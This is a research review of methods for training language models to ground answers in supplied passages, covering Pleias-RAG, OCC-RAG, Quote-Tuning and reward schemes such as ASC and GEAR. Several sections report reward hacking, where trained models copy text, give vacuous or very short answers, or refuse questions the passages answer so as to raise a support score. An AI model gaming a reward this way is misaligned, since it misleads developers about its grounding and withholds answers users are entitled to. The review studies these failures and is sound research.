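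A separate measure in the same study gives more reason to doubt the hallucination rates of zero. A model rates the factual consistency of each reply from 0 to 1. After dialogue training in both languages, the three Flan-T5 models scored between 0.08 and 0.10, although their hallucination rate was 0.0%. LLaMA scored highest, at 0.40. In English, Mistral's hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 0.1% during training, but its consistency score also fell, from 0.12 to 0.07. If nearly every reply were free of unsupported claims, these scores should be much higher. The consistency model may be unreliable on conversational replies and phrases such as "as noted in passage 1".

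The hallucination rate may also undercount unsupported claims. Pandya defines it as the share of replies that contain them, but in the GRPO stage, "hallucination" means only a marker whose number doesn't match any supplied passage. Under that definition, the rate would be zero for any model that never cites, and an invented booking number would not count. Pandya doesn't say that the evaluation used the narrower definition, but the results would be easier to understand if it had.

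Pandya also removed cited passages from the input in 100 examples to see whether the citation markers would disappear. For Flan-T5-Base, the share of markers that disappeared rose from 65% before training to 89% afterward. For Mistral, it fell from 77% to zero, so the trained model kept citing passages that were no longer there. Gemma also scored zero after training, but its score is not very informative because it had almost stopped citing in these examples.

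### What the comparisons isolate

Pandya compares each model with itself before training. The fall in hallucination therefore combines the effects of the markers, of practice at dialogue, and of imitating replies that were already faithful. One of the three collections, FaithDial, was made to encourage faithful replies. To measure what the markers add, Pandya would need to train the same models on the same dialogues with the markers deleted.

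Berchansky and colleagues trained models on the same questions with and without reasoning, so their results show the effect of reasoning. Comparing their three kinds of reasoning also gives a rough idea of what quotation adds. The comparison is only rough because the kinds differ in length and the sentence reasoning isn't pure paraphrase. In the example they print, about the band Tears for Fears, it repeats the passages almost word for word.

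Testing CopyPasteLLM without copied responses comes closest to isolating the effect of copying in the answer itself. However, the test measures accuracy on ConFiQA, where the model has to pick the answer that the text supports, and doesn't count unsupported statements around that answer.

### How a rate can fall without better grounding

A model can lower its hallucination rate by writing less. Suppose each statement has a chance q of being unsupported, independently of the others, and a reply contains n statements. The share of replies with at least one unsupported statement is

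1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each statement has a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, about 40% of ten-statement replies will contain at least one unsupported statement. If training shortens the replies to one statement each, that share drops to 5%, although each statement is as likely to be unsupported as before. CopyPasteLLM's replies had a median length of 126 tokens, compared with 199 for the prompted model, so counting replies with errors would favor CopyPasteLLM even if its statements were no more reliable.

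This effect may explain Flan-T5-Base's low starting rate. Before training, its English replies cited the right passage almost every time but shared very few words with the expected answers, so it was probably writing little more than the citation marker. Such replies contain almost no claims that could be unsupported, so we can learn almost nothing about grounding from the fall from 0.5% to 0.0%.

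Flan-T5-XL was the extreme case. After the English dialogue training, it gave an empty reply to every test question, so all its scores were zero, including the hallucination rate. Pandya rightly reports this as a collapse and attributes it to a learning rate that was too high for a model of that size. The problem was visible only in the replies. The model's loss on held-out data had looked normal because that test supplies the correct preceding words at every step.

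Refusing to answer also lowers the rate of unsupported statements, but it is harder to recognize as a failure because refusal is sometimes correct. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* found that adding more refusals to the training data reduced unsupported answers but also made models refuse when the context was sufficient. Its paired contexts revealed these unnecessary refusals.

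## Small models trained on millions of quoted reasoning traces

Two other teams each used more than three million examples to train small models for grounded question answering, far more than Pandya's 135,000. Both used mid-training, which continues training a base model (one that predicts text but hasn't yet been trained to act as a chatbot) on billions of tokens of specialized examples.

Small models need help using the passages they are given. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that models of up to 7 billion parameters failed to extract the answer 85% to 100% of the time when given a passage that contained it, mostly because they disregarded the passage. Adding passages also made the models give wrong answers to 42% to 64% of the questions they had previously got right. Other tests give less extreme results. For example, an untuned 1.7-billion-parameter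 Qwen3 model answers nearly half of HotpotQA's questions correctly from ten passages. The failure rate must therefore depend heavily on the questions, prompts and scoring.

### How Pleias built its examples

The French company Pleias released two models in April 2025, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, describe how they made the training data:

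1. They picked a passage at random from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and had a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google write a question that the passage could answer.
2. They searched a pool of at least 100,000 passages for others that matched the question's keywords, and kept up to ten.
3. A model wrote a reasoning trace that analyzed the question, assessed the sources and drafted an answer.
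4. The model then wrote the answer, with a quotation after each statement inside reference tags modeled on Wikipedia's.

For the last two steps, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model first wrote 4,000 seed examples. Langlais and colleagues extracted each quotation, matched it with its source, shortened it to the relevant part, and corrected the set to remove every invented citation. They then fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma on the seed examples and had it write the traces and answers for all 3,126,691 questions.

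Afterward they reapplied "some of" their filters to the full set, but they don't say whether these included matching the quotations. Even if only 1% of the examples contained an invented quotation, the students would have trained on about 31,000 such examples.

Like LlamaIndex's version of RAFT, this method has no verified answers, so if Gemma misread a passage, the student models learned the misreading. Langlais and colleagues also found that, too often, only the original passage and one or two others were useful for answering the question. This gave the student models limited practice at combining passages.

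The developers varied the training examples to prepare the models for real use. Early versions, which always trained on the same number of sources, sometimes invented the missing ones when given fewer, so each example in the final data contains between one and ten sources. The developers shuffled the sources in half of the examples. In about 5% of them, or roughly 156,000, they replaced the question with an unrelated one to teach the models to refuse.

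The models generate their quotations word by word. Langlais and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's citation feature. As far as they can reconstruct it, the model in that feature identifies a chunk of the source and software inserts the text. This prevents misquotation, but the inserted text can be as long as a paragraph. Generated quotations can be much shorter, and Pleias has its models mark omitted words with "(…)". An exact-match program would have to check the text on each side of that mark separately, and it wouldn't detect the omission of an important condition.

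### Quotations that contradict the answer

Langlais and colleagues tested the Pleias models on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They used a Gemma model to compare each final answer with the reference answer. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the Pleias models beat most other models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and were competitive with some with 7 to 8 billion.

These tests don't measure how often the quotations match their sources or support the statements before them. The researchers say a program could check the quotations against the sources, but they propose this check as a reward for future reinforcement learning and don't report its results for the released models.

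Two answers that the paper presents as successes show why accuracy isn't enough. The 350-million-parameter model gave both, on questions that models with 7 and 8 billion parameters had failed.

The first question asks for the 2011 population of the village at one end of the A5117, an English road. The village is Helsby, and its population was 4,972. In its analysis, the model mistakes the road's number for a population and looks for a village with 5,117 inhabitants. Its answer then gives both 5,117 and 4,972 as Helsby's population. After 5,117 it quotes "The A5117 runs between Shotwick and Helsby", which mentions no population and isn't exact, since the passage has "It runs" instead of "The A5117 runs". After 4,972 it quotes the right sentence exactly.

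The second question, in Italian, asks who first recorded the song that replaced "If You've Got Trouble" in the Beatles film *Help!*. The song was "Act Naturally", and one passage lists the original performers as Buck Owens and the Buckaroos. The model wrongly answers that the original artist was Lennon–McCartney. It adds that Lennon and McCartney wrote the song and the Beatles recorded it, and cites as support an exact quotation that names two other writers and Buck Owens. Both quotations in the answer would pass a string match.

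In each case the mistake first appears in the analysis, which mostly paraphrases the sources. The quotations come after the statements, whereas RAFT puts them first, so they came too late to prevent the mistakes. Copying the sentence about Buck Owens before the analysis might have prevented the error, though the model could still have misread it.

Two examples can't show how common such errors are, but they raise doubts about the scoring. Langlais and colleagues report that the 350-million-parameter model fully or partly solved 407 of the 864 questions that both larger models failed. The Beatles answer contains the correct name only inside a quotation. If the judge gave that answer credit for the quoted name, it may have credited other answers for the same reason.

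The models also had trouble when the sources were on the right subject but lacked the answer. When asked who the chess player Magnus Carlsen's wife is, with sources that never mention her, a model gave his general biography instead. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that the released version still does this. Their refusal examples may explain it, because the questions in them had nothing to do with the sources. A model can learn to refuse such questions based on the difference in subject alone, without checking whether the sources contain the answer.

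A later model from Pleias, with about 300 million parameters, still puts quotations after its statements. Its documentation includes a sample answer with two exact quotations about whether the Great Wall is visible from space. It doesn't include test scores.

### How OCC-RAG differs

Savkin and colleagues released OCC-RAG in June 2026, in versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They adopted the Pleias trace format but built the data differently. Their corpus has about 3.25 million examples:

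| Type of question | Examples |
|---|---|
| One fact from one passage | 2.78 million |
| Several facts from one passage | 262,000 |
| Several facts from different passages | 165,000 |
| Unanswerable | 43,000 |

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B wrote the single-fact questions, ten for each Wikipedia paragraph, each with a short answer. For distractors, the builders chose the paragraphs with the most similar wording from linked Wikipedia pages, which are harder to dismiss than random text.

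For the other answerable questions, the builders first turned passages into a graph in which each fact links two things. They then picked a path through the graph and had gpt-oss-120B write a question that follows it. One path leads from Karen Hayes, a television character, to the series "24", then to its main character, Jack Bauer, and finally to the Counter Terrorist Unit, where Bauer works. The resulting question is which unit the main character of Karen Hayes's series belongs to. The path fixes the answer before the question is written, which gives the builders something to check the reasoning against. In training, they used each of these multi-fact examples three times and each single-fact example once, which raised the multi-fact share from about 13% to about 31%.

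The builders made unanswerable questions by removing part of the supporting text and having a small question-answering model try to answer from the rest. If it got the answer wrong, they labeled the question unanswerable. This produces harder cases than Pleias's method because much of the relevant text remains. But a small model can also fail when the answer is available, so some of these examples probably train the student model to refuse unnecessarily.

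Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote the reasoning traces. Each has five sections:

- **Query analysis** breaks the question into the facts to find.
- **Source analysis** goes through the passages by number and notes what each contributes, or that it is irrelevant.
- **Reasoning** combines the facts.
- **Status** gives a verdict, either "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE".
- **Answer** gives a short answer or the phrase "Not enough information".

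The Status section is the main addition to the Pleias format. The model must give a verdict before it answers, so training directly penalizes a wrong verdict. Pleias-RAG also judges whether its sources are adequate, but only for questions it considers complex. For those it labels "trivial", it goes straight from the query analysis to the answer. According to Langlais and colleagues, every question in their three benchmarks is trivial in this sense, so the benchmarks don't test the full trace.

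### Four filters, none for quotations

Savkin and colleagues put each trace through four filters:

1. The format filter drops traces with a missing section.
2. The answer filter compares the trace's answer with the known one. For unanswerable questions, it drops any trace that gives an answer.
3. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gives a second opinion on answers that don't match exactly, since a correct answer may be worded differently.
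4. The length filter drops traces with more than 1,256 tokens of reasoning, or more than ten expressions such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suggest that the teacher was going in circles.

None of the four checks compares a quotation with its source. Both damaged versions of the Oberoi rationale, rewritten in this format, would pass all four because they are short and end in "Delhi". In an online discussion of the paper, a reply from the OCC-RAG side says the method relies on source numbers "rather than literal quote matching". It also says a judge model removes traces whose evidence doesn't fit their inferences, but the judge described in the paper compares only the answers.

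It is also unclear how much OCC-RAG quotes. The paper's abstract describes citations "grounded in literal quotes from the context", but the paper's example has no marked quotations apart from the titles of television series. The source analysis in the example copies some phrases, including 11 consecutive words about Karen Hayes, but mixes them with paraphrase, so a program couldn't tell which words are meant as quotations. The documentation for occ-ai's *OCC-RAG-1.7B* also describes a trace that cites sources by number and doesn't mention quotations.

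In one respect OCC-RAG is nevertheless closer to RAFT than Pleias-RAG is. Its copied phrases come before the answer, where they can influence it.

### The scores

Savkin and colleagues tested both families, along with general-purpose models. The ConFiQA scores are the share of replies that gave the answer from the context, averaged over the benchmark's three parts. The refusal scores come from MuSiQue's unanswerable questions.

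| Model | ConFiQA | Memorization ratio (lower is better) | Refusal | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias-RAG-1.2B | 37.3 | 25.3 | 21.9 | 48.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.8 | 12.7 | 54.7 | 47.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | 70.4 | 8.3 | 82.8 | 60.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 75.8 | 8.5 | 87.0 | 71.4 | 49.3 |
| OCC-RAG-0.6B | 79.9 | 5.2 | 86.9 | 57.6 | 36.6 |
| OCC-RAG-1.7B | 81.4 | 5.0 | 87.2 | 60.9 | 38.2 |

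On ConFiQA, even the smaller OCC-RAG model beat every general-purpose model tested, including some with 32 billion parameters. Size seems to matter much less for following a passage than for answering hard questions, where the larger models still did better.

OCC-RAG-1.7B starts from the same base model as Qwen3-1.7B, so the two Qwen3-1.7B rows help separate the effect of reasoning from the rest of the training. With Qwen3's own reasoning off, OCC-RAG leads by 32.5 points on refusal and 16.6 on ConFiQA. With it on, the leads shrink to 4.4 and 11.0, and there is no difference on HotpotQA. Ordinary reasoning can therefore produce most of the improvement in refusal without any training on citations or quotations. The remaining 11-point lead on ConFiQA is better evidence that the training taught the model something about following its sources.

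OCC-RAG's 7.5-point lead over Qwen3 with reasoning on MuSiQue may be partly due to its training data, because its multi-fact training questions use passages from MuSiQue's training set. The test questions are different, but both they and the unanswerable questions come from the same dataset. ConFiQA is the fairer test because none of the training passages came from it.

OCC-RAG may score high on refusal partly because it refuses too often. OCC-RAG-1.7B answered 38.2% of the answerable MuSiQue questions correctly, but Savkin and colleagues don't report how many of the others it got wrong and how many it refused to answer.

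### Replies that give neither answer

The published scores allow an estimate of how many replies the memorization ratio leaves out. Rearranging the formula for the ratio M_R gives the rate of remembered answers,

P_o = P_c × M_R / (1 − M_R),

where P_c is the rate of context answers. For Pleias-RAG this is 37.3 × 0.253 / 0.747, or about 12.6%. The estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over three sets of questions, and because a reply could contain both answers.

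| Model | Context's answer | Remembered answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias-RAG-1.2B | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65% | 9% | 26% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | 70% | 6% | 23% |
| OCC-RAG-1.7B | 81% | 4% | 14% |

About half of Pleias-RAG's replies gave neither the passage's answer nor the remembered one, so most of its low score doesn't come from relying on memory over the passage. These replies could be misreadings, inventions or refusals, and the published scores don't separate them. OCC-RAG's lead over Qwen3 also comes more from giving fewer such replies than from giving fewer remembered answers. The training seems to have improved OCC-RAG's reading at least as much as it reduced the model's reliance on memory.

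### Why such similar formats gave different results

Pleias-RAG and OCC-RAG both analyze the question, go through the sources and cite them, and each was trained on more than three million examples in this format. Their scores on ConFiQA still differ by 44 points, so a format that cites or quotes sources is not enough to make a model faithful to them.

Part of the gap may come from the test, which counts a refusal only if it contains the exact phrase that OCC-RAG learned in training. Savkin and colleagues instruct the other models to use that phrase, but a Pleias model's reply of "The sources do not mention this" would not be counted as a refusal.

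Pleias-RAG's score on TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables, also suggests a mismatch between the metric and the model's answer style. It scored an F1 of 8.4, compared with 53.6 for a general-purpose Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. F1 penalizes extra words, and Pleias-RAG writes full sentences with quotations. A fully correct 40-word reply that contains a three-word reference answer scores only about 14%.

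Reply length is a weaker explanation for the ConFiQA result, because a reply there counts as correct if it contains the context's answer anywhere. Long replies should do no worse by that measure, and Pleias-RAG scored 48.5% on HotpotQA under the same rule. The difference in faithfulness is therefore probably real, and several differences between the training methods could explain it.

| | Pleias-RAG | OCC-RAG |
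|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pleias's own, trained only on open data | Qwen3 |
| Multi-fact questions | Not built deliberately | 427,000, each seen three times |
| Refusal examples | About 156,000, with unrelated questions | 43,000, with part of the evidence removed |
| Verdict on the sources | Skipped for "trivial" questions | Before every answer |
| Known answers to check against | No | Yes |
| Check on quotations | Yes, at least for the 4,000 seed examples | No |
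| Copied text | After each statement, marked | Before the answer, unmarked |

Savkin and colleagues attribute the gap to their multi-fact questions, especially on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. That is plausible for those benchmarks, but it can't be the whole explanation, because practice at combining facts wouldn't by itself teach a model to refuse, and one of ConFiQA's three parts involves only a single fact.

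The base model could matter just as much. Qwen3-1.7B scored 64.8% on ConFiQA without either team's training, 27 points above Pleias-RAG. Without a score for Pleias's base model, we can't tell whether training made Pleias-RAG more or less faithful.

Pleias used more than three times as many refusal examples as OCC-RAG and got far worse results. If the gap in results isn't just due to the test's fixed phrase, the difficulty of the examples matters more than their number. The Carlsen example suggests the same, since the unanswerable MuSiQue questions also come with passages on related subjects.

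The comparison also doesn't support the idea that checking quotations makes a model more faithful. Pleias checked the quotations in its seed data and OCC-RAG's builders did not, yet OCC-RAG did much better. The checks may still have made Pleias-RAG's quotations more accurate, but none of these benchmarks measures that.

### The missing run and the missing outside tests

Savkin and colleagues compared versions of their method that used different base models and teachers, turned the teacher's own extra reasoning on or off, or began with single-fact questions. None of these runs removed the copied text, the source numbers or the trace as a whole, and the paper's appendices contain only a sample trace and the training settings.

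Such a run would be affordable, since the 0.6-billion-parameter model took 17 hours to train on eight H100 chips. It could also include the comparison between quotations and paraphrases that RAFT lacks, if the builder first marked the quotations in the source analysis. Rewriting three million traces would add to the cost, but a subset might be enough.

Nobody outside the two teams seems to have tested these models. The closest to an independent test of Pleias-RAG is the comparison by Savkin and colleagues, who built a competing model. OCC-RAG's scores come only from its own builders. In *Models for minimalist RAG*, Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026) repeat Pleias's performance claims when they review earlier work, but leave both model families out of their main comparisons.

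Their model, B1ade-1B, is another reason not to treat citations as a sign of better answers. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, rewarding only similarity to a reference answer. The model cited its sources in 42.4% of replies, compared with 36.9% of the examples it was trained on. They conclude that it learned to cite because citing made its answers more accurate.

But the reward may have directly taught the model to cite. It measures how much wording a reply shares with the reference answer, so if the reference answers contain citations, a reply that cites in the same way scores higher. In a test with retrieved passages, a judge model rated B1ade-1B lower than the untuned Llama model on correctness (0.541 compared with 0.636) but slightly higher on faithfulness (0.681 compared with 0.639).

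## Reinforcement learning that rewards supported or copied text

Supervised fine-tuning, as in RAFT and OCC-RAG, teaches a model to imitate text that someone else chose. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to write a good answer first, and a fabricated statement can directly lower the score. The drawback is reward hacking, in which the model learns to raise its score without doing what the developers wanted.

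Rewarding only correct final answers leaves the reasoning unchecked. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that search agents trained this way did not always reason faithfully from what they retrieved. When simple rules are used instead, such as points for using the right format, models often learn to mimic the format without reasoning any better, according to *CTRL-RAG* (2026). Other researchers have therefore tried rewarding copied text, supported sentences or useful evidence.

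### Quote-Tuning

*Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduces Quote-Tuning, which trains models to reproduce Wikipedia's exact wording without giving them any passages to copy. The method encourages them to recall the text from their training data, which presumably included Wikipedia.

This requires a fast way to check whether a string occurs anywhere in Wikipedia. They use a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can check this almost instantly without storing the text, at the cost of an occasional false match. An answer's score, called QUIP, is the share of its 25-character stretches that occur in Wikipedia. Training has three steps:

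1. The model writes several answers to each of 20,000 questions from Natural Questions.
2. A program picks two answers of similar length whose scores differ by more than a set margin.
3. DPO trains the model to prefer the answer with the higher score.

This is preference optimization, not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, but the score does the job of a reward.

In one pair, both answers correctly say that "Jeopardy!" is older than "Wheel of Fortune." The preferred answer, which scores 31.4, says that Merv Griffin created both shows and that they first aired in 1964 and 1975. The other, which scores 1.99, adds an apparently invented second creator of "Wheel of Fortune" called Roy Leonard. The method scored the more accurate answer higher here, although it does not check facts.

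Quote-Tuning raised the average score of Llama-2-7B-chat on Natural Questions from 34.9 to 54.5. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 54.2% to 61.8%, while the share of informative ones fell from 92.0% to 89.5%. The researchers suggest that the model had become more inclined to decline to answer, which may explain part of the gain in truthfulness. Still, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%.

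Without the length rule in step 2, the trained model's answers were about 9% shorter than the original model's on Natural Questions and 14% shorter on ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum.

A 25-character match covers only four or five words. One answer from a trained model states that the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar "has won the award a record six times". Most of that phrase would still match Wikipedia if the answer named another player. Zhang, Marone and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones. They also didn't test the method with supplied passages. A model that has become better at recalling Wikipedia might rely less on a passage that contradicts Wikipedia.

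### Why a support reward favors copying

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, study a reward that depends on supplied passages. The reward R is the share of an answer's sentences that a support checker accepts. They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie in verbatim matches of five words or more, and as self-written otherwise.

Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are self-written. Let s_c and s_a be the shares of each kind that the checker accepts. Then

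R = (n_c s_c + n_a s_a) / n.

Writing ρ for the share of copied sentences, n_c / n, gives

R = ρ s_c + (1 − ρ) s_a = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a).

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than self-written ones, the reward rises with every sentence that the model copies instead of writing.

Human labels suggest a large gap between the two kinds. Pham and colleagues sorted 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth, whose annotators had found errors in 12.2% of the self-written sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones. With s_a = 0.878 and s_c = 0.981, the reward at two levels of copying is:

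- ρ = 0.2: R = 0.878 + 0.2 × 0.103 = 0.899
- ρ = 0.8: R = 0.878 + 0.8 × 0.103 = 0.960

The share of unsupported sentences in the whole answer falls from 10.1% to 4.0%, but 12.2% of the sentences the model writes itself are still unsupported. To get the same reward without copying more, the model would have to cut that 12.2% to about 4.5%, and copying is probably much easier to learn.

Whether this counts as less fabrication depends on what one wants from the model. An answer with 4.0% unsupported sentences misleads readers less often than one with 10.1%, even if its sentences are copied. But the improvement comes from copying the passages and doesn't make the model any more reliable when it has to combine or explain what it has read. The formula also ignores whether the copied sentences answer the question.

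The formula also treats s_a and s_c as fixed. Models may copy simple facts and use their own words for harder inferences, in which case they couldn't replace those inferences with copied text. However, among answers to the same question, those that copied more received higher rewards for every model and dataset in the study.

Rewording a source can introduce an error. According to one passage, California does not tax California Lottery winnings but does tax lottery winnings from other jurisdictions. An untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model began its answer with "California does not tax lottery winnings", which is too broad, although its next sentence mentioned the exception. Copying the original clause would have avoided the mistake.

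### What models learned from the reward

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to maximize this reward and tested it on ASQA. They call a sentence vacuous if the checker would accept it given only the question and no passage. Exact match here is the share of reference answers that appear in the reply. All figures except the word counts are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
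|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

GRPO alone nearly maximized the reward. The copy share almost doubled, the answers shrank to 14 words, and exact match fell by 18 points. By the end of training, 81% of the answers contained no sentences the model had written itself. Anyone looking only at the reward would have concluded that the model had almost stopped fabricating.

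Llama-3.1-8B learned a different way to earn the reward. Its copy share fell to 4.6%, and it gave answers such as "A song was released." The checker accepted these because a question about a song already implies that the song exists. The reward reached 99.8% and exact match fell to 0.5%.

Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the original model. With this penalty, Qwen3.5-9B copied as much as the original model, but it refused more than twice as often and its answers became shorter and less informative. The effect was much stronger on ELI5 and ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, where the two Qwen models that Pham and colleagues trained with the penalty declined 44% to 76% of questions.

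The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the copy share from the reward. The researchers set the multiple equal to the support gap s_c − s_a, which was 0.071 for this model, so that copying would no longer increase the reward. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions. A refusal contains little copied text, and the high reward suggests that the checker classified most refusals as supported. Across all models and datasets, 47% of the refusals under this penalty were for questions that the passages answered at least in part.

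DPO also increased copying, although it compares whole answers and has no explicit term for copying. In a further run, the two answers in every pair had almost the same copy share, but training the model to prefer the better-supported answer still raised its copy share from 38.8% to 44.9%.

### Credit for each sentence

GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces that word. A good sentence in a poor answer therefore becomes less likely, and a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely. Using answers from the untrained models, Pham and colleagues estimated that GRPO would barely distinguish between copied sentences and self-written, supported ones. Among the sentences whose probability would change, it would make 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the self-written, supported ones more likely.

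Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, vacuous or unsupported. Otherwise its credit depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5, for p above 0.5.

A sentence with p = 0.75 gets a credit of 0.58, and one with p = 0.99 gets 0.99. A sentence's advantage is its credit minus the average credit, divided by the standard deviation, with both computed over all sentences in all answers to that question.

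Pham and colleagues give an example with two answers. Answer 1 has two supported, self-written sentences and one copied sentence, so its support reward is 1. Answer 2 has two supported, self-written sentences and one unsupported sentence, so its reward is 2/3. If every credited sentence earns the full credit of 1, the advantages are:

| Sentences | GRPO | Authored-Sentence Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, self-written and supported | +1 | +0.71 |
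| Answer 1, copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| Answer 2, self-written and supported | −1 | +0.71 |
| Answer 2, unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and discourages two good ones because they appear in the same answer as an unsupported sentence. It also rewards the model for omitting the unsupported sentence, since answer 2 would then score 1. With ASC, the good sentences in both answers get the same advantage.

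The researchers tested ASC on four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and five datasets, three of which were not used in training. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the error rate of self-written sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported self-written sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%. The average error rate fell from 4.7% to 2.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 24.9% to 16.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. Models other than the checker used in training made these judgments. Copying, vacuous sentences and refusals were all less common than in the untrained models in all 20 combinations.

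Human annotators confirmed part of this result. They compared 250 pairs of sentences that Llama-3.1-8B wrote itself in answers to ELI5 questions, without knowing which sentences came from the trained model. They found 33.2% unsupported before training and 24.8% after. They also compared 75 pairs of whole answers and rated most of them as ties. They preferred the trained model's answer in 22 pairs and the original model's in 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

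A simpler version of ASC, which scores sentences separately but credits copied and vacuous ones if the checker accepts them, had a lower average error rate than ASC on three of the four models. But it copied more and wrote fewer supported sentences of its own. When the researchers removed only the copy test from ASC, the error rate of Qwen3.5-9B's self-written sentences fell on three datasets and rose slightly on two. Withholding credit from copied text therefore seems mainly to keep the model writing its own sentences, rather than to make them more accurate.

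Every model in the study had to answer "in your own words", so copying broke the instructions as well as exploiting the reward. Pham and colleagues note that where an application prefers verbatim quotation, an ordinary support reward already produces it. It does produce copying, but few users would want 14-word answers that leave out much of what they asked for. ASC also has a drawback, because it gives no credit for a justified refusal and makes models answer some questions that the passages don't cover.

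### Copying inside the reasoning

Pham and colleagues study copying in the final answer, but in a quoted rationale, the copied text is part of the reasoning. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, measured how much seven models copy from their input as they reason. They used GSM-Infinite, a set of arithmetic word problems hidden in long lists of irrelevant quantities. The programs that generate these problems record which sentences are relevant, so the researchers could tell whether the copied text was useful.

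Overlap_n(y‖x) measures the share of n-token sequences in the reasoning y that also appear in the text x. With inputs of 64,000 tokens, 52.7% of the ten-token sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning also appeared in the input. All seven models copied more as the input grew, and Claude Opus 4.5 copied the least.

They examined the link with accuracy most closely in DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding up their results for problems of different difficulty gives these totals:

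| Share of ten-token stretches copied | Problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 208 | 55% |
| 20% to 40% | 721 | 64% |
| 40% to 60% | 105 | 11% |
| 60% or more | 16 | 0% |

Accuracy is slightly higher with 20% to 40% copying than with less than 20%, but it collapses above 40%. Only about one problem in nine is above 40%.

This is a correlation, and it comes from long arithmetic problems. Fang and colleagues checked that difficulty doesn't explain it, since accuracy also collapsed among problems that need the same number of steps. But a model may start copying because its reasoning has already gone wrong. The longest reasoning traces also tended to be the most heavily copied, and many of the smaller Qwen models' copied traces ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, which makes them wrong but not fabricated.

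What the models copied also differed between right and wrong answers. The researchers divided the overlap with the relevant sentences by the overlap with the distractors:

r = Overlap₁₀(y‖evidence) / Overlap₁₀(y‖distractors).

If 12% of the stretches match the evidence and 4% match the distractors, the ratio r is 3. Correct answers had a higher typical ratio than incorrect ones for DeepSeek-V3.2 and five of the six other models. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which copied so little that the ratio was not very informative.

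### Rewarding evidence and penalizing distractors

Fang and colleagues turned this observation into a reward called GEAR (Grounding Evidence-Aware Reward):

R = R_acc + α Overlap₃(y‖evidence) − β Overlap₃(y‖distractors),

where R_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, α = 0.1 and β = 0.3. Suppose two replies are correct and 20% of each one's reasoning overlaps with the evidence. If one has a 10% overlap with distractors, it scores 1 + 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.99. If the other has a 40% overlap, it scores 1 + 0.02 − 0.12 = 0.90. A correct reply always scores at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so the model can't make up for a wrong answer by copying.

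The reward needs training data with the evidence marked. For ordinary documents, the researchers first picked one to three chunks, then had a model write a question that those chunks could answer. They treated the rest of the document as distractors. They kept a question only if a model could reach the same answer from the chosen chunks alone, which is similar to the sufficiency check on quoted rationales.

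The researchers trained three Qwen3.5 models on 3,200 problems with GSPO, a relative of GRPO. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Reward | 9B | 35B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.2 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| Correct answers only | 70.2 | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| Correct answers and evidence overlap | 61.9 | 71.2 | 72.9 |
| GEAR | 74.8 | 76.2 | 77.4 |

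GEAR scored 2.1 to 4.6 points higher than training that rewarded only correct answers. Adding only the reward for copying evidence lowered scores by up to 8.3 points, even though that reward applied only to relevant text. The distractor penalty by itself also lowered scores. In a test with shorter inputs, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 72.0 with the penalty, 78.5 with the reward for correct answers alone, and 81.3 with GEAR.

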